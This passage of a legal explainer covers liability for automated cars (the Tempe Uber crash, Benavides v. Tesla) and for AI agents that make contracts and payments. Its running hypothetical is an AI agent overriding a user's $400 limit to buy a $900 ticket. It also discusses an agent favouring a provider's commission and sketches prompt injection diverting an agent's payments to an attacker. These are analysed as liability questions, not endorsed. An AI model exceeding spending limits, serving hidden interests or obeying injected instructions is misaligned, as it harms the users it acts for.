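A person who moves to the back seat keeps the driver's duties until someone else takes over or the feature disengages. Because nobody can then reach the controls, they also risk committing the new offence of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight, which carries up to two years in prison, or up to life if the vehicle kills someone.

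But if the car has an authorised feature that needs no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator is overseeing the trip, the occupant is more like a taxi passenger and may sleep. The presence of a steering wheel does not make the occupant a user-in-charge, but it might still matter under the older offence of being drunk "in charge" of a vehicle if they could switch to manual driving on the way home.

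In the United States, an occupant's access to the controls may matter more. Many states' drunk-driving laws cover anyone in "actual physical control" of a vehicle, which can include a person asleep at the wheel of a parked car. Florida's standard jury instructions define this as being in the vehicle and capable of operating it, whether or not the person is doing so. A robotaxi passenger with no way to drive does not meet that definition, but an owner in the front seat of a Level 4 car with working pedals might. The owner could argue that Florida deems the engaged system to be the operator for purposes of traffic law, and it is unsettled which argument would win.

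Texas makes it an offence to be intoxicated while "operating" a vehicle, and its highest criminal court has interpreted that word to cover any action that enables the vehicle's use. Choosing a destination and pressing "start" could arguably count as operating an automated car.

Under German law, someone who activates a highly automated function (roughly Level 3) is still the driver, as section 1a provides, so the drink-driving rules apply to them. A Level 4 vehicle operating in its approved area under a technical supervisor has no driver, so those rules do not apply to a drunk passenger.

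A drunk owner's liability should arguably depend on whether they can reach the steering wheel, because they might grab it. But punishing them for letting the car drive removes one reason not to drive home themselves. Locking the controls during the trip would directly prevent them from taking over. In Great Britain, the trip would still need a licensed operator.

### The Tempe crash

The user-in-charge may look away from the road. In two American crashes, the human was supposed to keep watching.

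On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system drove a mapped route by itself, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

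The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. It also could not account for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers had seen people do so.

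The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the human act. By then the crash was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. Vasquez looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

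The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds in which to begin a response that prevented the crash. But they also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed:

- Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Later tests suggested that the standard car would have avoided the crash or reduced its speed.
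- It had removed the second person who used to ride in each test car.
- It had cameras pointed at its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

The NTSB added that research across many industries shows that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they miss more failures when failures are rare. Improving a system can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain. Uber's design relied on that supervisor when the software had run out of options.

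Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber faced no criminal charge; an Arizona county attorney had concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for one. The company settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. It resumed testing in December 2018 with the Volvo's emergency braking switched on, a second person back in the car, and real-time monitoring of its safety drivers' attention. It sold its self-driving unit two years later.

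### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee had to supervise it constantly. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

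McGee had a great deal of control. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that he had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road, and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He accepted that stopping at signs was his job, but he also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning.

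Tesla also had months of notice. It recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months that McGee owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. The same order records that Tesla neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of the feature. Tesla's manual said the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him engage it on a two-lane country road.

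In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), full compensation was $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was $19.5 million and $23.1 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

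In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, is pending. The attorneys general of those three states want the court to reverse the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court based the cap on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the company would owe about $170 million in total.

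*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had faulted the car for lacking a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber responds that none of these was then standard in the industry, and that braking for objects beside the road could cause collisions with the car behind. It also argues that if juries punish companies for leaving out safety features, companies will offer fewer of them.

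The argument is strongest on braking, where there is a real trade-off, and weaker on the strikeouts. The car had already flagged McGee as inattentive 23 times, and it seems a longer lockout would have needed no new hardware. A longer lockout might not have saved anyone, though, since the plaintiffs' own expert conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot.

### The moral crumple zone

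People in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and the organisation behind it. The blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

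The argument therefore has two parts, one about who gets the blame and one about how much control they had. The Tempe crash fits the first part well, since Vasquez, the safety driver, was the only person a criminal court punished, while Uber, which had switched off the spare braking system and removed her colleague, was not charged. It fits the second part less well, because Vasquez could have put the phone away, and she had a few seconds in which looking up would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But she could not control whether the job suited a human being at all. Uber had access to research on that question and recordings of its own drivers.

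The safety investigators criticized the company in most of their findings about it, and did not blame her alone. But those findings had limited legal force because federal law bars using an NTSB report as evidence in a civil claim for damages. A victim's lawyer would have had to prove the same failings from other sources.

*Benavides* is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because McGee had his foot on the accelerator and a clear view of the junction, and he did not bear all the blame. The jury assigned him 67% of the fault, but Tesla owed by far the largest sum in damages. The business groups would say that this is the opposite error, in which a careless person's fault is shifted to the company with the most money, but the 67% finding counts against that reading.

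The type of case helps to explain the difference. A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, whereas a criminal court decides only whether the defendant is guilty. To divide fault, the jury needs evidence of what the manufacturer did, and the manufacturer holds much of it. Electrek reports that an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and that the judge later sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Without that data, McGee's admission that he was looking for his phone would have been a larger part of the evidence.

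Germany's technical supervisor is harder to blame in this way, because a supervisor who received no signal has breached no duty. But if a company gives one supervisor so many shuttles that requests pile up, a slow answer could look like the supervisor's failure when the cause was the company's staffing decision.

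## Is an absent user bound by the contracts an AI agent makes?

An AI agent that books a flight makes a contract with the airline, which will expect payment. This differs from a driverless car running a red light, which breaks a rule but makes no promise to anyone. In the flight example, the user is probably bound to pay for the $900 ticket despite the $400 limit, and then has to seek the extra $500 from the provider.

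A lawyer could argue on either of two grounds that the user is bound. Under agency law, which courts developed for human representatives, the answer depends on whether the agent had authority to act for the user. Attribution instead treats the software as a tool and its acts as the user's own. American legislatures chose attribution about 25 years ago, but they had simpler programs in mind, and courts have decided few cases so far on agents that shop for consumers.

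### When one person can bind another

The standard summary of American agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 2006. Courts often follow it, though it is not a statute. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) both start from its definition of agency. Under that definition, the principal must agree that the agent will act for them and under their control, and the agent must agree to do so. So if a neighbour buys you a lawnmower without being asked, they are not your agent and you don't have to pay for it.

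An agent's actual authority depends on what the principal told the agent and what the agent could reasonably infer from it. Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although other services cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the boss stressed the urgency and didn't mention price, but would not have had it if the boss had set a $100 limit.

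Apparent authority rests on what the principal led the third party to believe. Suppose a boss has let an assistant charge courier bills to the company's account for years, then privately sets a $100 limit. The assistant then charges a $150 FedEx bill. FedEx has no way to know about the limit, so the company must pay the bill and take up the overspending with the assistant. Desai and Riedl explain that third parties are protected because nobody could safely do business with an agent if principals could keep the profitable deals and disown the bad ones.

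A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act, which means adopting it afterwards. They can do this through words or conduct, such as keeping the goods while knowing the important facts. They have to adopt the whole deal, so they can't keep the goods while rejecting the price.

In return for this power, the agent must put the principal's interests first, take reasonable care, stay within the authority given, pass on facts the principal would want to know, and keep accounts. An agent who breaches these duties can lose pay and owe damages. An agent who hides that they represent someone else becomes a party to the contract, and so may have to pay the seller personally. The principal must reimburse what the agent properly spends.

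### Why a computer program is not an agent in law

According to the Restatement's commentary, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Only a person can be an agent, and "person" here means a human being, an organisation with legal capacity or a government body. A program cannot consent to anything, own money or appear in court.

Kolt points out that this commentary is weaker than it looks. It describes the position "at present", which leaves room for change, and it relies on a single article from 2000 without mentioning earlier scholars who disagreed. Scholars still disagree. Anthony Bellia argued in 2001 that a relationship between a user and a bot would be unrecognisable as agency, while Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that agency law already treats agents as having intelligence and discretion, and as sometimes acting against instructions. One compromise is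 to apply more of agency law as software becomes more autonomous.

But greater autonomy would not solve the problem of remedies. Suppose a human travel agent ignored the $400 limit. The user could sue the travel agent for the extra $500. If the user had done nothing to make the airline believe the agent had authority, the user would owe the airline nothing, but the airline could sue the travel agent. Anyone who makes a contract for someone else implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so.

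Software cannot pay either claim. If courts treated it as a legal agent, the airline could have nobody to sue over a purchase outside the software's authority. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects that agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes hardest to control. His reason is that the law frees the principal from liability for unauthorised acts and presumes that the agent is responsible for them.

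A claim against the provider can fill part of the gap, but Desai and Riedl expect providers' terms of service, like other software contracts, to disclaim any promise that the product will work perfectly. The user of a cheap AI travel service could therefore have a weaker remedy than the customer of a human travel agent, even though the same mistake cost each of them $500.

### Statutes that attribute the software's acts to its user

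The main American statute on automated contracts is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The conference, now known as the Uniform Law Commission, also wrote the 2019 model act on driverless cars. The law firm Proskauer's guide, *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted UETA.

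UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing each action. Despite the name, its drafters regarded such a program as a tool, and they explained in their commentary that a tool's user is generally responsible for the results. They were writing about software that followed preset instructions, but they foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition.

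Section 14 deals with the objection that the user was asleep. Under Massachusetts's version, the General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as someone buying a ticket from an airline's website. Ohio's version, in Trellis' *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction contracts terms*, also provides that ordinary contract law determines the terms.

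So a user cannot escape a contract merely because no human reviewed the purchase. But section 14 provides only that a contract "may" form this way, and it has no rule for software that goes beyond its user's instructions.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar gap. Under section 101(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, "so long as the action of any such electronic agent is legally attributable" to the person it would bind. The Act covers interstate and foreign commerce, so it also applies in New York. However, it does not settle whether the user is bound by the $900 ticket purchase, because the user and the airline would dispute whether the purchase is attributable to the user.

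Section 10 of UETA lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel its effect if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must promptly notify the other side, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The rule would cover, for example, a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. The parties cannot remove this protection by contract. Under section 10, the ordinary law of mistake governs most other errors, including those made by a shopper's own software.

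The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations trade law body UNCITRAL, attributes an AI system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on their own procedure for attribution (Article 7). A surprising outcome is not enough to change this. UNCITRAL explained in a working paper that it can be difficult to account for what an AI system did and to trace the result to the will of a particular party, so it wrote a rule that does not depend on finding that will.

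Under Article 8, however, the other party cannot rely on an automated action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A sleeping user would therefore have to show both that they could not reasonably have expected the $900 fare and that the airline knew or should have known they did not expect it.

The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. The UN Information Service (2024) describes it as a framework for automation in international contracts, so it may not cover a family's holiday booking. The European Law Institute adopted separate model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make consumer contracts, according to the working draft *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026).

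Attribution is harder to justify when the instruction is vague. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, another law firm's analysis, quotes the legal scholar Lauren Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. A user who says "sort out my trip" has not clearly agreed to any particular fare. But people often commit themselves to terms they haven't seen, for example by giving a human agent broad discretion. Under the Restatement, the principal must then accept the agent's reasonable choices, even ones they later regret. Scholz's objection is therefore more persuasive for an unusual purchase than for an ordinary one.

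### Quoine v B2C2 and the knowledge of programmers

The leading case on mistakes by trading software is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used its own software to trade there. On 19 April 2017, B2C2 sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether at roughly 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin.

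Nobody chose that price on the day. Quoine had changed some passwords without updating a program that needed them, so its platform stopped receiving outside prices and ran short of offers. The platform then wrongly calculated that two customers with borrowed funds no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them at whatever price was available. The only offers left were B2C2's, priced using a fallback of 10 bitcoin that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set for times when the software lacked market data.

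Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But no human at B2C2 had known about the trades while they were happening. The court therefore had to decide whose knowledge counted.

A four-to-one majority of the judges looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so Boonen had in effect made its decisions in advance. He had not set the fallback price to exploit someone's mistake, so Quoine's defence failed and it was liable for reversing the trades.

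In his dissent, Lord Mance asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices, and concluded that the trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test seems better suited to AI agents. A programmer rarely decides in advance what an AI agent will pay for a particular flight, and the same request can produce different results on different nights. To apply the majority's approach, a court would have to choose whether to examine the knowledge of the user who gave the instruction, the provider that built the service or the developer that trained the model. Each knew something different, and perhaps none of them considered a $900 fare.

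The two customers are the closest parallel to an absent user. Software bought on their behalf at prices far above the market while they weren't watching, and the majority found no mistake that undid the trades. An absent user who paid twice the market price would have a weaker case for undoing the contract. But the customers had agreed to platform rules that made completed trades final, and a court could treat a consumer more generously.

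### Moffatt v Air Canada

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's answer to a customer. Jake Moffatt was planning to travel after his grandmother's death when the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

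The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because a company is responsible for all the information on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 (C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees). Desai and Riedl find the airline's argument predictable. They warn that the more independence the law attributes to software, the more companies will use it to limit their liability.

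In the Air Canada case, a consumer relied on a chatbot that spoke for the company, whereas when an AI agent buys a flight, the airline relies on software that speaks for the consumer. If the principle is that people answer for the software they deploy, the absent user is in Air Canada's position. But the provider of a commercial AI agent resembles Air Canada more closely than the user does, because Air Canada chose what its chatbot was for and could correct it, while the user can do little more than give instructions.

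*Moffatt* is also a narrow precedent. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

### Can the user escape the $900 ticket?

The user's most natural argument is that the agent exceeded its authority. This argument probably fails under attribution, because the $400 limit was a setting on the user's own tool. Someone who programs a bidding tool badly cannot use the tool's error as a defense against the auction house.

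Agency law gives the user more to argue, but the user is probably still bound. The agent had no actual authority to spend $900, because the user had ruled it out. Apparent authority depends on what the airline saw, which was a logged-in customer, the right passenger details and a valid card. Apparent authority concerns beliefs about a representative, so it fits awkwardly if the airline didn't realise that software was involved and thought it was selling directly to the user. But under a related rule in the Restatement, a principal who stays hidden cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would expect.

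The user has a stronger case if the airline knew it was dealing with an agent it did not trust. United announced in November that it was moving to block unauthorised assistants, partly because of unintended purchases. An airline that recognised such an assistant and took the $900 anyway could not easily claim it reasonably relied on the agent's authority.

Mistake is a less promising argument. Section 10 of UETA does not fit, because the user made no error in dealing with the airline and most airline websites show the price before payment. Under the general law of mistake, an American court can undo a contract because of one side's serious mistake about a basic assumption, but only if that side did not bear the risk of the mistake. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. A $900 fare is unremarkable, and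 a court might well decide that a person who lets software buy tickets overnight takes the risk of a bad purchase.

The user might then argue that the seller should have noticed, but the airline never saw the $400 limit. The argument would be much stronger if the agent had sent the limit to the airline's system with the payment. No employee would have read it, so a court would face the same question as in *Quoine*. It would be odd if a company that automated its checkout could claim not to know what its own computers had received. Lord Mance's test avoids that result, since any honest seller who saw a $400 limit beside a $900 price would have stopped the sale.

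However, a seller who learns the most a shopper will pay may raise the price to that amount. An agent could reduce this risk by sending the limit only after the airline has quoted a fare.

A user who learns the price in the morning and takes the flight anyway has probably ratified the purchase. A user who doesn't want the flight should object at once to both the airline and the provider. They may not need a legal argument, because a US rule has long required airlines to hold a fare for 24 hours or allow free cancellation within that time, if the flight is at least a week away. They may also get their money back under the rules on disputed card payments, even if the contract is valid.

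Small changes to the facts could alter the outcome:

| Change to the facts | Likely result between user and airline |
|---|---|
| The user said "get me home, whatever it costs" | The contract binds the user, who had authorised a price of this kind |
| The user typed $4,000 instead of $400 in the agent's app | The contract binds the user, because the airline had no way to know of the slip |
| The airline's system charged $90,000 for an economy seat | The user can probably escape, because any seller would recognise the error |
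| The agent passed the purchase to a sub-agent | Attribution gives the same answer as before. Under agency law, an agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a sub-agent, but the airline could still rely on what it saw |

### The scholarly dispute

Kolt uses agency law to diagnose what goes wrong when people delegate. An agent usually knows things the principal doesn't, has to interpret incomplete instructions, may serve someone else's interests, and may pass the work on. All of these can happen when an AI agent books a flight while its user is asleep. For example, the agent has access to fares the user will never see. Neither Kolt nor Desai and Riedl argue that courts should simply apply agency law to software.

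The usual remedies, incentives and monitoring, are harder to apply to AI agents. An employer can promise a bonus or threaten dismissal, but software has no inherent interest in money. A designer could build in such an interest, but Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts that agency law tries to prevent. AI agents also often fail because they lack competence, which a bonus would not fix. Monitoring is difficult because agents can work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Kolt also quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the circularity of asking humans to check systems built to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways.

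Desai and Riedl reply that online commerce already constrains agents. An agent can buy something only through a seller's interface, which requires valid credentials and a payment that the bank approves. In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book that competing pricing programs have pushed to $24 million, and the card company declines the payment. Sellers and banks can also refuse to deal with a provider whose agents cause too many returns, which gives the provider a reason to improve them even if the software itself doesn't respond to incentives. Kolt accepts much of this and favours dividing liability among those who design, operate and use agents.

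The book example shows that payment systems can stop absurd purchases. They are less likely to stop ordinary ones, such as a $900 fare, which is within many people's credit limits and looks like any other fare. Desai and Riedl add that developers can code spending limits into the software, which would have worked here. But the provider has to set those limits properly, and the existing payment system does not ensure that it will.

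Desai and Riedl's own proposals concern loyalty and disclosure. Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Desai and Riedl argue that this does not rule out a conflict of interest. They imagine an agent with a $450 limit that buys a record player for $350 when another shop sells the same model for $300, because the agent's provider earns a commission from the more expensive shop. The agent has obeyed its instructions, so the user cannot complain that it exceeded its authority, and may never discover the lower price. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents to avoid such conflicts. They suggest that, because software can be tested, a company might be able to prove it had done so and receive legal protection in return.

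Kolt also values loyalty but regards translating it into software as, at some level, the AI alignment problem, the unsolved challenge of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Training an agent to be loyal also does not create a legal duty or give the user a claim against a company, which the user would need if the agent favoured the commission anyway. Kolt adds that perfect loyalty to one user could harm other people.

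Desai and Riedl acknowledge that agency law does not require anyone to disclose that an AI agent is acting. They recommend disclosure anyway, so that businesses can judge whom or what they are dealing with. The drawback for users is that a seller may turn the agent away. Desai and Riedl also suggest that an agent explain any irreversible step before taking it, so that the user can correct it. That would help only a user who is awake and at their desk.

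A more basic objection is that an AI agent has no single principal, since the developer and the provider also steer it, as Cheong and colleagues observe. Desai and Riedl cite OpenAI's February 2025 model specification, which ranks the platform's instructions first, then those of the business building on the model, and then the user's. They conclude that if a company gives such an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's, the agent legally works for the company. Kolt also asks who the principal is, and whether the companies that pay for these systems may expect them to serve the companies' commercial interests.

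The best reply is that agency law has never required a principal to have sole control. Two people can appoint the same agent, and a human travel agent follows an employer's policies and an airline's fare rules as well as the customer's wishes. The airline can also tell who bought the ticket without knowing who shaped the software. But this is only a reason to let the sale stand, not a reason to make the user bear the cost of a choice that other parties' instructions may have caused.

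Courts could address both points by treating the provider as the user's agent and the software as the provider's tool. A company can consent to act for someone, hold money and appear in court, so the user could sue it for breaking the $400 limit. The airline could still rely on apparent authority. Providers will probably deny in their terms of service that they are anyone's agent, but under the Restatement that label is not decisive, because agency depends on what the parties agreed and did. A provider that takes a customer's card and instructions and promises to book their travel looks much like a travel agent, but it is unsettled whether courts will treat it as one.

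## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment the user did not intend?

Even when a sale binds the user, someone else may have to bear the $500 loss. A user who can't get the airline to cancel the $900 ticket may ask their bank for a refund, as people do after a stranger uses their card. In the United States, a bank must usually refund most of a thief's purchase, but it owes nothing when a friend borrows the card and overspends. An AI agent that ignores its spending limit is legally much closer to the friend than to the thief.

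In October and November 2026, large US banks tried to keep agents out of their customers' accounts. Some also rewrote their terms. Under Citi's terms, a payment counts as the customer's own even if a thief made it with a login the customer had given to an agent. That term probably conflicts with federal law for consumer accounts.

### What counts as an unauthorised transfer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers electronic payments from consumer bank accounts, including debit card purchases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applies it through rules called Regulation E. Under the rules' *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

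An exception removes much of this protection from people who delegate. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer "furnished" the means of access, such as a card, PIN or password, to the person who made it. The exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. Under the CFPB's commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" when a relative or co-worker they gave access to exceeds the authority given. *AI in banking*, a blog post by Backbase, which sells software to banks, gives the example of someone who hands over a payment card for a sandwich and finds that the other person has bought a Tesla, a loss the bank does not have to cover.

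When a transfer is unauthorised, the consumer's share depends on how quickly they report it:

- If they report within two business days of learning that the card or login was lost or stolen, they lose at most $50.
- If they report later, they can lose up to $500. Beyond the first $50, the bank can charge them only for transfers made after the two days, and only if it shows that a prompt report would have prevented them.
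- If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and they don't report it within 60 days of the bank sending that statement, there is no cap on later transfers that a report would have stopped.

Suppose a thief buys a $900 ticket on Sunday night, and the user discovers the theft on Monday but waits a week to call the bank. If the thief buys nothing else, the user owes only $50. If the thief buys a second $900 ticket on Friday, the user owes $500. If the thief buys a third ticket three months later and the user still hasn't read the statement, the user could also owe the full $900 for that ticket.

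These limits are generous to someone who wasn't watching. The two-day period starts only when the consumer learns of the theft, so it doesn't run while they are unaware of it. Under the official commentary, carelessness doesn't raise the limits either, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card. Consumers are expected to act once they know, and the closest thing to a duty to watch is having to read a bank statement within two months.

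### Is software a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which leaves out software. A user whose agent overspent might therefore argue that the exception doesn't apply, because they gave their login to a program, not a person.

That argument is self-defeating because a transfer is unauthorised only if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it. If the program isn't a person and nobody else was involved, the consumer made the payment with a tool, and the protection does not apply.

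The bank can also point to the provider, which counts as a person because it is an organisation. If the provider's servers hold the login, the user has furnished it to the provider, and the overspending resembles the case of the co-worker who exceeded their authority. The user therefore seems to bear the loss however a court reads "person".

The user may have the strongest case when the agent runs entirely on their own laptop. The login never reaches the developer, so the user can argue that they furnished it to nobody and that the developer initiated the payment through faulty software. This reading is strained, because few people would say that a spreadsheet's maker initiates the payments that a bad formula causes. According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead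 to litigation.

### The $900 ticket in three versions

Suppose the user has given the agent either a debit card and the login to its account, or a credit card. The table shows the most that the user, rather than the bank, would lose.

| What happens overnight | Bank account or debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the $400 limit and buys the $900 ticket | $900 | $900 |
| A thief steals the stored login or card details and buys a $900 ticket for themselves | $50 if the user reports within two business days of learning of the theft; possibly more if they report later | $50 |
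| The agent buys the $900 ticket after the user has told the bank to stop honouring it | Nothing, unless the user benefits from the ticket | Nothing, on the same condition |

In the overspending case, the user fails on two grounds. They supplied the means of access, and they benefited by receiving a ticket in their own name, even though it was expensive. They can still claim the extra $500 from the provider if its terms of service allow it.

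The theft is different because the exception covers only a person the consumer gave access to, and the user gave none to the hacker who broke into the provider's servers. The CFPB's commentary also protects a consumer who handed over the card or code because of fraud or robbery. The user bears $50 of the loss and the bank bears $850. Under card network rules, the merchant often bears the loss from fraud in an online sale, so the airline might end up paying the bank's share. The bank could also try to recover the money from the provider that lost the login.

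The wording of Regulation E doesn't settle who bears the loss when an attacker hijacks an agent. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, a technique called prompt injection, so that an agent reading the page sends the attacker $900. Nobody has stolen the user's login. The user would argue that the attacker initiated the transfer and used the agent to do it. The bank would compare the agent to a customer who is tricked into sending money to a scammer, which Regulation E generally doesn't cover because the customer initiated the transfer. The user's argument seems better, because a scammed customer at least decided to pay someone, and this user didn't.

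Users can regain the protection by telling the bank to stop honouring the agent's payments. The notice has to reach the bank, so switching the agent off in the provider's app isn't enough if the provider still holds the login. The CFPB treats notice as effective even outside business hours, although a bank need not staff a telephone line all night. Changing the password as well is safer, since the bank may be unable to tell the agent's visits from the customer's. A user who takes a flight they did not mean to book has received a benefit, so they should reject the ticket at once if they want the money back.

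### Paying by credit card

For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cap the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, even if the cardholder reports it late. Backbase notes that Visa and Mastercard went further than the law requires, and that customers came to expect zero liability.

However, use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the person using it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Because apparent authority counts, it is harder for a cardholder to rely on private instructions. In *Martin v. American Express*, a 1978 Alabama appeals court case, a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to spend no more than $500. He had also asked American Express in writing not to let charges on the account exceed $1,000. The associate ran up about $5,300. The court held that the $50 cap didn't apply, because a cardholder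 who voluntarily lets someone use the card has authorised the charges that follow.

A user who tells the card company that an agent may spend only $400 could get the same answer. It is safer to say that the agent may no longer use the card at all, because the commentary to Regulation Z, like Regulation E, protects the cardholder after that. A virtual card number with a hard limit would be better than either, because the $900 charge would fail and nobody would need to argue about authority.

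The main advantage of a credit card is that the user can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. A debit purchase takes the user's own money immediately, and under Regulation E the bank then normally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days and sometimes longer if it provisionally returns the money. The debit and credit rules both put the burden of proving authorisation on the bank, which helps the user after a theft but not when they admit they gave the agent the card. Cardholders can also dispute goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed, but here the airline delivered the ticket it sold.

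### US banks shut out outside agents

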